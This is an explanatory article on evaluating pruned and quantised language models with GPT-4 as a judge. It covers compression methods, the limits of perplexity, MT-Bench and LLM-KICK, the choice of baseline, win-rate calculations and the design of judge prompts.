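# Using GPT-4 as a judge of response quality for compressed language models: prompt design, rubric and known biases

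## Compressed models and why GPT-4 is asked to grade them

Large language models (LLMs) compute their answers from billions of stored numbers called weights. Engineers often shrink a model before putting it to use, by deleting some of the weights or storing them less precisely. The smaller copy, called the *compressed model*, may give worse answers than the original, called the *dense model*. One way to measure the loss is to have another language model, the *judge*, grade the compressed model's answers. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". From 2023 the usual judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

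Developers compress models to cut costs. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues noted in *GPTQ* (2022) that the 175 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-3 fill 326 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than any single graphics processor could then hold. Retraining a model of that size after shrinking it would be extremely expensive, so the methods below all compress a finished model in one pass. Most first run a small sample of text, called the calibration data, through the model to record the inputs each layer receives.

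### Pruning and quantisation

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and the share of zeros is the sparsity. In *unstructured* pruning the zeros may fall anywhere. An *N:M pattern* allows at most N non-zero weights among every M consecutive ones, so 2:4 leaves two survivors in each group of four. Take eight weights and delete half of them, smallest first:

| | First four weights | Last four weights |
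|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.9, −0.7, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5, −0.05, 0.2, 0.03 |
| Unstructured, 50% | 0.9, −0.7, 0.6, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2:4 | 0.9, −0.7, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.2, 0 |

Both pruned rows have a sparsity of 50%, but the 2:4 row has lost the 0.6 and kept the 0.2, because each group has to lose two. The pattern is attractive because NVIDIA's processors have circuits that multiply such matrices faster, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that pruning half of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, lowered its mean accuracy on seven tasks from 59.7% to 56.2% without a pattern and to 48.8% with 2:4.

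*Magnitude pruning* deletes the smallest weights first. It ignores the inputs, which is a mistake in language models, where a few inputs are about a hundred times larger than the rest. *Wanda*, Sun and colleagues' method, therefore scores each weight by its size times the norm (roughly, the overall size) of the input it multiplies. A weight of 0.1 on an input of norm 20 scores 2, and a weight of 0.9 on an input of norm 1 scores 0.9, so Wanda deletes the second weight, although it is larger. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the ones it removes.

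Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores them with fewer bits. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the basic operation as

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where N is the number of bits and Δ the gap between neighbouring levels. Suppose a group holds the weights −0.8, 0.33, 0.12 and 0.05, and N is 3. Then Δ is 0.8/4 = 0.2. Dividing by it gives −4, 1.65, 0.6 and 0.25, which round to −4, 2, 1 and 0. The computer stores these small integers and multiplies them by 0.2 when it needs the weights again, which come back as −0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. One weight has vanished and another has grown by two thirds.

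*Round-to-nearest* rounds each weight to the nearest value available at the lower precision. *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (Kogan, 2025) calls it perhaps the simplest technique but still defends it as a practical choice. *GPTQ* rounds the weights column by column and, after each step, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the error. *AWQ* finds the roughly 1% of weights that are multiplied by the largest inputs, scales them up before rounding and scales their inputs down to match, which reduces their relative rounding error. A label such as W4A16 means that the weights use 4 bits and the activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it runs, use 16.

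### What perplexity and multiple-choice scores miss

Most papers on compression report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token in light of the ones before it. Lower is better. A perplexity of 2.5 corresponds to choosing, at each step, among two and a half equally likely tokens.

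Perplexity can stay almost unchanged even when compression seriously harms a model's performance. Frantar and Alistarh brought the open model OPT-175B to 60% sparsity with a negligible rise in perplexity. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, tested compressed versions of the chatbot Vicuna on factual questions. Perplexity did not change significantly up to 45–60% sparsity, but most pruning methods seriously reduced performance on their benchmark, LLM-KICK, sometimes at only 25–30% sparsity.

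Perplexity can stay the same after compression even when the model's predictions change, partly because it averages log-probabilities over tokens. Suppose the dense model gives two tokens a probability of 0.4 each, and the compressed model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The product is 0.16 for both models, so both have a perplexity of 2.5, although the compressed model has become much worse at one token and much better at the other. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared quantised models with their 16-bit originals token by token and found differences that looked like symmetric noise around zero. Such noise on the log-probabilities leaves their average unchanged, however strong it is. Dutta and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not claim that compression adds exactly such noise.

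Perplexity is also an average dominated by common words. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small quantised models could still define rare words, and found pairs of models with nearly the same perplexity curve but opposite results. Perplexity did clearly identify the builds that were broken outright, and it can make some finer distinctions. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial tasks, it ranked the compressed models correctly for classification but not for questions with numerical answers, where GPTQ had the better perplexity and AWQ gave the better answers.

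Perplexity is also measured on a fixed text, where the model predicts each token from the tokens that actually precede it. When a model writes its own text, each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next, so one bad choice can lead to a loop or an early stop. *CompressionBench* (2026) reports this kind of failure in pruned models, which produced repeated or truncated code, whereas most of the 16-bit model's errors were complete programs that failed their tests.

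Multiple-choice accuracy, the other standard measure, has a related weakness. The right answer is already on the page and the model only has to prefer it. According to *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a pruned model often still ranks the right answer high but no longer produces it when it has to write the answer itself. The evidence there comes mainly from heavy pruning and multilingual questions, and milder compression may behave differently. Still, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, found a similar gap after 4-bit quantisation with AWQ, which is mild by comparison. Llama-3.1-8B went from 61.4% to 61.2% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 30.2% to 22.0% on a set of mathematics problems that it had to work out in writing. (It lost nothing on the one test of instruction following, so the damage was far from general.)

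Dutta and colleagues read answers from Llama-2-70B-chat and two quantised copies whose MMLU accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's. When asked for a story that began with a given sentence, the 4-bit copy left the sentence out. When asked to list only books published after 1980, it included some from 1954. They saw problems like these on about 30 questions. They concede that such a reading is subjective, but a missing opening sentence is hard to attribute to taste. They also found that even when total accuracy holds steady, many individual answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they call flips.

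A compressed model has the same design and training as its dense parent, and is meant to replace it without users noticing. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that this makes evaluation harder than it is for two unrelated models. The evaluation has to detect a small difference between two very similar sets of answers, whereas any measure would do if compression changed models drastically.

### What the judge does

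To grade a compressed model, a script sends it a list of questions and saves the answers. The script then pastes each question and answer into a template, the judge prompt, which contains the grading criteria and the format for the verdict. The template holds one answer in *single-answer grading* and two in *pairwise comparison*, where GPT-4 scores both or picks the better one. GPT-4 replies in ordinary prose but gives the verdict in a fixed format, such as a number from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets, so that the script can extract it. The model's score is the average over all questions.

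*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what grading by GPT-4 adds to a multiple-choice test. Two chatbots correctly answered that the money supply rises when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. When then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, one said three times that the money supply would increase, while the other explained interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 preferred the second, noting that the first was repetitive and lacked clear examples.

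People can also grade responses, but human grading is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues, who treat human opinion as the standard a judge has to meet, had 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes in their study of six models. Compression research needs more grades than that because every method, bit width and sparsity yields another model to test. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade 33 versions of five models on 160 answers each, which makes 5,280 grades for one table.

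Older automatic measures take little compute, but they do not suit the task. ROUGE and BLEU, which come from research on summarising and translation, count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. This works tolerably when good answers resemble each other, but two good blog posts about a holiday in Hawaii may share almost no phrases, and no reference post exists to compare them with.

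### From the Vicuna benchmark to MT-Bench

The first widely used GPT-4 judge appeared in LMSYS's blog post *Vicuna* on 30 March 2023. LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and other universities, had trained a chatbot called Vicuna-13B and wanted to compare it with its rivals. The group chose eight categories of question, including roleplay, coding and mathematics, and Fermi problems (which ask for rough estimates of quantities without looking them up). GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the group selected ten per category to form the *Vicuna benchmark* of 80 single-turn questions. GPT-4 was then shown Vicuna's answer beside a rival's and gave each a score out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail.

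Vicuna scored a total of 638 points over the 80 questions, 92% of ChatGPT's 693, and the post's title described this as "90%* ChatGPT Quality". The asterisk referred to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". LMSYS also said that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, and that the method was not yet rigorous.

In June 2023, much the same group published a more careful paper, Zheng et al., which introduced *MT-Bench*. Like the earlier set, it has 80 questions in eight categories of ten, but these were written by hand and each has a second turn that builds on the first. The categories are writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. In one writing question, the model composes a blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In a mathematics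 question, it computes f(2) for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, then finds an x for which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 0, the first turn already gives a solution to the second. Each turn is scored, which gives 160 scores per model. The paper also reported that GPT-4 agreed with human voters in more than 80% of cases, excluding ties, which did much to make the method credible.

Both question sets were meant to distinguish between different chatbots, whose scores were far apart. In the Vicuna post, Vicuna-13B scored 694 points and LLaMA-13B, the model it was trained from, scored 513, a gap of about 2.3 points per question. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave Llama-2-70B-chat an average of 7.43 and the 4-bit copy with the missing opening sentence 7.02, a gap of about 0.4. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but the second gap is less than a fifth of the first.

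Newer models have now replaced GPT-4 as the judge. Von Rad and colleagues used GPT-4o for some of their tests of safety and reliability. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) used three open-weight judges to rate the explanations that quantised models give for their own answers. When GPTQ reduced Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits, the trustworthiness score for its natural-language explanations fell by 0.20 with DeepSeek-R1 as judge, 0.67 with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.14 with Gemma3-27B.

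## Choosing what the compressed model is compared with

The measured loss depends on the judge, as the three open-weight judges of quantised Qwen2.5-7B showed, and on the baseline, which is the answer compared with the compressed model's. The baseline can come from the dense model, an unrelated chatbot, or a copy of the same model compressed by another method. Each baseline tests something different, and a compressed model can do well against one and badly against another.

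### Pairwise, single-answer and reference-guided grading

Zheng and colleagues describe a third format, reference-guided grading, in addition to pairwise comparison (where GPT-4 may also declare a tie) and single-answer grading. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a correct solution, which GPT-4 uses as a check and does not score. A researcher can add such a solution to either of the other two formats.

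Pairwise comparison becomes expensive as the number of models grows, because n models form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A dense model and 15 pruned copies of it make 120 pairs. With 80 questions, and each pair of answers judged in both orders, GPT-4 has to give 19,200 verdicts. Grading the same 16 models one answer at a time takes 1,280 verdicts, and comparing each model only with a fixed outside baseline, in both orders, takes 2,560. Evaluation software often uses a fixed baseline. In EvalScope's *Arena Mode*, the user names one baseline model, and the tool compares every candidate with it and reports win rates and a ranking. MT-Bench's own code uses gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, as the baseline unless the user picks another.

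Single-answer grading is cheaper, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle differences between two particular answers. They also expect its scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts do when the judge model changes. They turned single scores into pairwise verdicts and checked these against GPT-4's direct comparisons. On first-turn answers, the two formats agreed 97% of the time when neither gave a tie, but only 70% of the time with ties included, where random guessing would give 33%. Only 662 of the 1,138 comparisons had a winner in both formats. The study included models as far apart in quality as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. A compressed model and its parent should produce many more close calls, which is where the formats mostly disagree.

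Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *The Comparative Trap* that language-model judges tend to favour wordy answers and an authoritative tone, and that these preferences grow stronger when they compare two answers directly. So although the pairwise format may pick up smaller differences in quality, it is also more sensitive to style.

The evidence for adding a reference solution comes from grading mathematics answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare LLaMA-13B's and Vicuna-13B's answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders. In 14 of the 20 judgments, GPT-4 called a wrong answer right. It could solve some of these problems on its own, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. Telling GPT-4 to work out a solution before grading reduced the failures to 6, though it often repeated the mistake it had just read. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate request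 and added that solution to the judge prompt, the failures fell to 3.

A reference requires one extra answer per question, and the same answer serves for every model under test. It is only useful when a question has a right answer, unlike a request for a blog post about Hawaii. For compressed models it seems well worth the extra work. Li, Ning and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* that quantisation harms multi-step mathematics much more than common-sense reasoning. In the quantised Llama-2-70B, about half the mathematical errors were faulty logic and about a fifth were calculation mistakes. An answer with one faulty step can still read fluently, and a judge without the reference may well accept it.

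### Turning verdicts into one figure

Suppose that GPT-4 gives the compressed model's answer to question i the score cᵢ, and the baseline answer the score bᵢ. Over n questions the *mean score* and the *relative score* are

$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i, \qquad R = 100\% \times \frac{\sum_{i} c_i}{\sum_{i} b_i}$$

On MT-Bench, n is 160, one score for each turn. The figure of 92% for Vicuna-13B against ChatGPT was a relative score, which exceeds 100% whenever the model outscores the baseline. That is unremarkable against a weak chatbot, but when the baseline is the dense parent, it more likely means that the true difference is small and the compressed model scored higher by chance.

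When GPT-4 picks winners, or when the researcher only counts which score is higher, the result is a number of wins W, ties T and losses L. The *win rate* has two common forms, one that drops the ties and one that counts each as half a win:

$$\text{without ties: } \frac{W}{W+L} \qquad\qquad \text{with ties: } \frac{W + T/2}{W+T+L}$$

Win rates ignore the size of each loss, so two compressed models with the same mean score can have different win rates. Suppose one model matches its parent on 76 of 80 questions but drops from 8 points to 1 on the other four, which lowers its mean by 28/80 = 0.35. A second model has the same drop in its mean because it loses one point on each of 28 questions and matches its parent on the rest. If ties count as half a win, the first model has a win rate of 47.5% and the second 32.5%. If ties are excluded, both have a win rate of 0%, because neither ever beats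 the parent. A user would probably notice the first model's four large drops before the second's 28 small ones, but the first model's win rate with ties is close to the 50% that an undamaged model would get.

### An outside model as the baseline: LLM-KICK

Jaiswal and colleagues chose an outside baseline for the part of LLM-KICK that tests how well a model follows instructions. They compressed Vicuna-7B without retraining it and had the copies answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench. Beside each answer they placed one from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 family. GPT-4 scored both on a ten-point scale for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and explained its scores. The dense Vicuna-7B went through the same procedure. These are the mean scores for the pruned copies:

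| Sparsity | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 7.763 | 7.763 | 7.763 |
| 10% | 7.567 | 7.645 | 7.731 |
| 20% | 7.621 | 7.500 | 7.546 |
| 30% | 7.201 | 7.188 | 7.202 |
| 40% | 6.208 | 6.905 | 7.071 |
| 50% | 3.308 | 6.206 | 6.838 |

Jaiswal and colleagues call a compressed model *matching* if its performance is no more than 5% below the dense model's. The dense model scores 7.763 here, so the threshold is 0.95 × 7.763 = 7.375. Wanda passes at 20% sparsity with 7.546, a loss of 2.8%, and fails at 30% with 7.202, a loss of 7.2%. The other two methods also pass at 20% and fail at 30%. A straight line between Wanda's two scores crosses the threshold at about 25% sparsity, the limit the paper reports for pruning in general. No model with an N:M pattern was matching.

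The limit depends heavily on the choice of 5%. Earlier work on sparse networks often allowed a loss of 1% or none, and Jaiswal and colleagues deliberately relaxed this to a drop they could accept "before calling the compressed model useless". With a 1% tolerance, the threshold would be 7.685, and the only pruned model to pass would be the one Wanda pruned to 10% sparsity.

Below 30% sparsity, the table gives little reason to prefer one method. Magnitude pruning, the crudest of the three, has the lowest score at 10% and the highest at 20%. The paper describes it as comparable to the newer methods or slightly better in this range, but the scores support only "comparable". The methods differ clearly only under heavier pruning. At 50% sparsity, the model pruned with Wanda keeps 88% of the dense model's score, compared with 80% for SparseGPT and 43% for magnitude pruning. The researchers also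 counted the distinct tokens in the answers and found that compressed models produced fewer, which means they repeated themselves more.

A pass threshold can give inconsistent results when scores are noisy. LLM-KICK also has GPT-4 grade summaries of news stories, again beside summaries from text-davinci-003, with 100 stories in each of three length classes. The dense model scored 5.883 for coherence on long stories, which sets the threshold at 5.589. The model pruned with SparseGPT fails at 20% sparsity with 5.533, then passes at 30% with 6.067, a higher score than the dense model's. Removing more weights is unlikely to have improved the model, so these mean scores probably vary by several tenths of a point for reasons unrelated to pruning.

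A second table in the paper gives 8-bit copies of Vicuna-7B instruction-following scores of 9.74 with GPTQ, 9.72 with AWQ and 9.81 with LLM.int8(), another quantisation method. These are about two points above the dense model's 7.763, but storing the weights less precisely should not make a model a quarter better. On MMLU the same copies score between 47.1% and 47.8%, against 47.1% for the dense model, so only GPT-4's scores look out of line. The paper does not explain the difference, which could come from a changed judge prompt, another version of GPT-4 or another way of computing the score. Readers can at most compare the three 8-bit scores with each other, not with the dense model's score.

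The dense model's score is also nearly 1.8 points higher than the 6.00 that Zheng and colleagues reported for Vicuna-7B on MT-Bench, using single-answer grading. Jaiswal and colleagues used different prompts and showed GPT-4 a rival answer, both of which could have contributed to the gap. The sample prompts in LLM-KICK's appendix also have room for just one question and one answer per model, so the study may have left out the second turns, which tend to score lower.

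The first GPT-4 evaluation of this kind suggests that it matters which outside model supplies the rival answer. In that test, by LMSYS, Vicuna-13B earned 638 points beside ChatGPT but 694 beside the much weaker LLaMA-13B. The difference of 0.7 points per question, for the same model on the same questions, is larger than the loss of 0.56 that made Wanda's copy fail at 30% sparsity. Some of the difference may be chance, but GPT-4 probably also marks an answer more generously when the other answer is poor.

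LLM-KICK guards against this by comparing the dense model and all its compressed copies with the same answers from text-davinci-003. If this comparison shifts every score by the same amount, the shift cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. But GPT-4 might score a badly damaged answer more harshly because it appears next to a sound one, which would make the loss look larger than it is. The data to check this must exist, since GPT-4 scored the baseline answers afresh for the dense model and for each of the 15 pruned copies. If the baseline's mean score rose as the copies got worse, the scores would depend on the contrast between the two answers. Jaiswal and colleagues do not report that mean for any of these runs, so readers can neither check this nor calculate a relative score.

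Individual verdicts are similarly hard to interpret. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 compared text-davinci-003 with a copy of Vicuna-7B pruned to 10% sparsity on a question about education. It found both answers accurate and comprehensive but called the pruned model's "slightly less detailed and organized". The dense Vicuna-7B might have lost to the same text-davinci-003 answer for the same reason. Only the difference between the two Vicunas' averages is informative about the effect of pruning.

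Comparing a compressed model with an outside baseline cannot measure the effect of compression unless the dense model is scored too. For example, GPT-4 was used to compare Guanaco, a 2023 family of chatbots with 4-bit weights, with ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored each answer to the Vicuna questions beside ChatGPT's, once in each order, and the two relative scores were averaged. Guanaco-65B reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score, Guanaco-33B 97.8% and Guanaco-7B 87.0%, while GPT-4 reached 114.5%. The 99.3% is good evidence that a 4-bit model can be a strong chatbot, but it does not measure how much quality was lost to quantisation, because no 16-bit Guanaco was scored. Guanaco also differs from ChatGPT in size, design and training, and any of these differences could hide such a loss.

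### The dense parent as the baseline

The direct way to find out how a compressed model differs from the original it would replace is to compare their answers side by side. To test AWQ on chatbots, Lin and colleagues reduced Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B to 3 bits with round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ, and had GPT-4 compare each copy with its 16-bit original on the 80 Vicuna questions. They gave GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, for 160 trials per copy. At both sizes, the AWQ copy did better against the original than the copies made with the other two methods.

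If a compressed model is compared with its dense parent, a copy that has lost no quality should win about as often as it loses, so its expected win rate is 50%. A win rate against text-davinci-003 doesn't show the effect of compression unless the dense model's win rate is also known. However, comparing a copy with its parent requires the judge to separate very similar answers, and many trials may end in ties or depend on the order of the answers. The result also doesn't measure absolute quality, because the copy isn't penalized for failing a mathematics problem that its parent can't solve either.

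The dense model can also serve as the baseline without appearing in the prompt. Li and colleagues used single-answer grading on MT-Bench, with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and read the loss off as the difference between two means. Their scores for two Llama-2 chat models were:

| Weights | 13B, first turn | 13B, second turn | 70B, first turn | 70B, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5.72 | 5.05 | 6.26 | 5.99 |
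| 8-bit | 5.95 | 5.31 | 6.49 | 5.83 |
| 4-bit | 5.74 | 4.65 | 5.91 | 5.55 |
| 3-bit | 5.38 | 4.26 | 5.86 | 5.12 |
| 3-bit with AWQ | 5.71 | 4.19 | 6.38 | 5.44 |

Li and colleagues conclude that 4-bit weights lower both models' scores by more than 0.3 points. This holds in both turns for the 70B model but only in the second for the 13B model, whose score rose by 0.02 in the first turn and fell by 0.40 in the second. Averaged over both turns, the 13B model lost 0.19 points, or 3.5%, which is within LLM-KICK's tolerance of 5% but exceeds the 2% that Li and colleagues use for their recommendations. The 8-bit copy of the same model gained 0.25 points. Rounding the weights should not improve a model, so this gain is probably due to chance, and the loss of 0.19 could be as well.

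Losses measured in this way may carry over from one study to another better than the scores do. Dutta and colleagues, who also had GPT-4 grade answers to MT-Bench, reported 7.43 for the 16-bit Llama-2-70B-chat. In Li and colleagues' table, the same model averages 6.13 over the two turns, 1.3 points lower. Yet the 4-bit copy lost about 0.4 points in both studies. With only two studies, the close match may be luck, but it is still a good reason to grade the dense model again in every study instead of borrowing its score from another.

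### A rival compression method as the baseline

Researchers who propose a compression method usually want to know whether it beats existing ones, and GPT-4 can compare the compressed models directly. *OmniQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented a quantisation method that learns how far to clip the largest weights before rounding. The paper reduced the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat to 3 bits with OmniQuant, AWQ and round-to-nearest, and had GPT-4 compare the copies with each other on the Vicuna questions. As in the AWQ test, GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, giving 160 trials per comparison. The win rates exclude ties.

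For the 7B model, OmniQuant beat round-to-nearest in 80.3% of the decided trials and AWQ beat it in 69.4%, but in the direct comparison between OmniQuant and AWQ the win rate was exactly 50%. The odds of beating round-to-nearest were about 4.1 to 1 for OmniQuant and 2.3 to 1 for AWQ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from their wins and losses, the ratio of these odds gives OmniQuant odds of roughly 1.8 to 1 of beating AWQ, or an expected win rate of about 64%. The actual rate may be lower because there were few trials, or because the two methods fail on different questions, in which case no single scale of strength would fit all three comparisons. For the 13B model, AWQ did worse than round-to-nearest, while OmniQuant still did better.

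Leaving out the ties makes it hard to tell how large these advantages are. If each trial counts separately, 80.3% could mean 122 wins, 30 losses and 8 ties, or 61 wins, 15 losses and 84 ties. If ties count as half-wins, the win rate is 79% in the first case and 64% in the second. In the second case GPT-4 rated more than half the trials as ties, which would matter to a developer choosing between the methods.

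The comparison with rivals also leaves out the dense model. An 80.3% win rate could come from two nearly undamaged copies, one slightly better than the other, or from two badly damaged ones. Perplexity suggests that all three methods did some harm. For the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no chat training, Shao and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 at 16 bits. With the same 3-bit settings, it rose to 6.03 under OmniQuant, 6.24 under AWQ and 6.66 under round-to-nearest. Their GPT-4 test ranks the three methods but cannot show how much of the chat model's quality the best one kept.

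### The same answers under three baselines

This invented example shows the three baselines side by side. Four models answer four questions, and for simplicity, the judge's score for an answer does not depend on which other answer it is shown with.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8.50 |
| Compressed model | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7.75 |
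| Rival compressed model | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Outside model | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.00 |

The compressed model's results depend entirely on its opponent:

| Baseline | Wins, ties, losses | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside model | 4, 0, 0 | 100% | 100% | 129% |
| Dense model | 0, 1, 3 | 0% | 12.5% | 91% |
| Rival compressed model | 3, 1, 0 | 100% | 87.5% | 124% |

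A paper that compared the compressed model only with the outside model could correctly report that it beats a known chatbot on every question, and one that compared it only with the rival could correctly report a clear advance in compression. Neither comparison would show that the compressed model scores 9% lower than its parent and would fail LLM-KICK's test.

Adding the dense model to the first comparison does not always reveal the loss from compression. The outside model is so weak that the dense model also beats it on all four questions. Both therefore have a win rate of 100%, and compression seems to have done no harm. An outside model that beat both every time would be equally uninformative, because both win rates would be 0%. Relative scores against the outside model still show the 9% loss, since the dense model's is 142% and the compressed model's is 129%. Researchers who prefer win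 rates need to compare the compressed model directly with the dense model, or compare both with an outside model about as strong as the dense model.

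## The judge prompt: system message, layout and order of output

Researchers usually base their judge prompt on one of two early examples, the Vicuna template of March 2023 or the MT-Bench prompt of June 2023. These differ most in the order of the output. With the Vicuna template, GPT-4 writes two scores and then explains them, while with the MT-Bench prompt it writes the explanation before the verdict.

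### The parts of a judge prompt

A request to GPT-4 consists of a system message, which normally holds standing instructions, and a user message. Zheng and colleagues put all the instructions of their pairwise prompt in the system message and only the question and the two answers in the user message. The system message begins with GPT-4's role, to "act as an impartial judge". This is followed by the task (choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better), the criteria, a request for a short explanation, and warnings not to let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names affect the decision. The last sentence specifies the format of the verdict, which is a letter in double square brackets, with A or B for the better assistant and C for a tie.

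In the user message, one line marks the start of each answer and another marks its end. Long answers contain headings, lists and sometimes questions, so without these lines GPT-4 might misidentify where one answer ends and the next begins. The lines are probably even more useful for answers from compressed models. A badly damaged model may keep generating text and write the user's next question itself, and the end line shows that this text is part of the model's answer.

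The Vicuna template, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) reprint in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, has the opposite layout, with the question and answers first and the instructions last. Neither group tested whether the order matters. It can matter when a model answers questions rather than judging answers. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general rules to the prompts of two small models and found that the effect depended on the model and on where the rules were placed. In the worst case, a model that had to answer from supplied documents and cite them passed 9 of 30 tests, down from 26.

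There is little direct evidence on whether the role sentence changes the scores. Zheng and colleagues tried versions of their prompt that renamed the assistants, changed the form of the verdict or cut some of the instructions, but they did not try another role. *SLMJury* (2026) tests each judge under six personas and also without any system message, but the personas contain grading rules as well as roles. For example, the "highly critical academic reviewer" has to lower the score when uncertain, and the "supportive teacher" has to give partial credit. Such rules would probably change the scores under any role, so a difference between the personas would not show the effect of the role itself. A clean test would keep the rules and change only the role. Until there is one, it is easy to use the same role sentence for the dense model and all its compressed copies.

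If the judge prompt doesn't set an output format, the judge may reply "low relevance" when the script that extracts the verdict needs a number. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives this example and recommends formats such as a label followed by a value, or JSON, which puts values in named fields that programs can read. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of their pairwise prompts, GPT-4 made no format errors as a judge, while Vicuna-13B made them in 22.5% to 78.8% of its replies, depending on the prompt. Many of these errors were clear sentences, such as "Answer A is better than answer B", that the script couldn't interpret.

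If the script drops questions when it can't read GPT-4's reply, and unreadable replies are most common for answers full of repeated text, it leaves the compressed model's worst answers out of its average. A script can also misread a verdict in double brackets, because nested lists in Python use them too. If GPT-4 quotes such a list from a coding answer before giving its verdict, a script that takes the first match will extract the list's contents instead. Taking the last match is safer when the verdict comes at the end.

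### Which prompt LLM-KICK used

Jaiswal and colleagues write that for the instruction-following part of LLM-KICK they "closely follow the prompt design setting in MT-Bench". Their appendix prints the prompt for general questions, and it is much closer to the Vicuna template:

| | Vicuna template | MT-Bench, pairwise | LLM-KICK, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the instructions | After the answers | Before the question | After the answers |
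| Names of the models | Assistant 1 and 2 | Assistant A and B | Assistant 1 and 2 |
| Criteria | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, detail | Vicuna's four, plus depth and creativity | Vicuna's four, plus factual information and length |
| Verdict | Two scores from 1 to 10 | A, B or a tie | Two scores from 1 to 10 |
| Order of output | Scores, then explanation | Explanation, then verdict | Scores, then explanation |

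The wording also suggests that Jaiswal and colleagues took the form of their prompt from the older Vicuna benchmark, though their 80 questions seem to come from MT-Bench. Both the Vicuna template and the LLM-KICK prompt tell GPT-4 to begin with "a single line containing only two values", the scores, separated by a space. The MT-Bench prompt has no such phrase, and the LLM-KICK prompt lacks MT-Bench's double brackets. A sample of GPT-4's output on news summaries, also in the LLM-KICK appendix, begins with pairs of scores such as "8 7" and compares the summaries only afterwards.

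A reader relying on the paper's description would wrongly assume that GPT-4 gave its explanation before its score. They would also miss that LLM-KICK lists length among the qualities to rate, while MT-Bench instructs GPT-4 not to let length affect its rating. Repeating the experiment with the actual MT-Bench prompt would therefore be a different test.

### Scores first or explanation first

Each token of GPT-4's reply depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. If x is the prompt, s the score and e the explanation, the probability of a whole reply is

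$$\text{score first: } p(s \mid x)\, p(e \mid x, s) \qquad\qquad \text{explanation first: } p(e \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, e)$$

In the score-first reply, e does not appear in the term for s. GPT-4 gives the score before it writes about the answers, so any faults it finds while explaining cannot change the score. The explanation does depend on the score, which makes it a justification of a score already given. So when GPT-4 called a pruned model's answer less detailed than its rival's in LLM-KICK, that may be a fair description of the answer, but it is weak evidence of why the score was lower.

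Wang and colleagues tested the effect of output order on answers by ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B to the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark. Three of them independently marked each pair as a win, a tie or a loss, and the majority verdict counted as correct. With the Vicuna template, GPT-4 matched the majority on 52.7% of the pairs. When they rewrote the template so that GPT-4 gave its explanation before its scores, accuracy rose to 56.5% at the same cost. The gain is about three questions out of 80, too few to prove much, but ChatGPT gained more as a judge, from 44.4% to 52.6%, which makes it less likely that GPT-4's gain was due to chance. The order wasn't quite the only change, since the new template also put each score on its own labelled line.

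Asking for the explanation before the scores also lets the researcher average the scores from several explanations. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write several for each pair, each with its own scores, and took the mean. Three explanations raised accuracy to 58.7% and the cost of judging all 80 pairs from $2.00 to $3.19. Six raised accuracy to 60.9% and the cost to $6.38.

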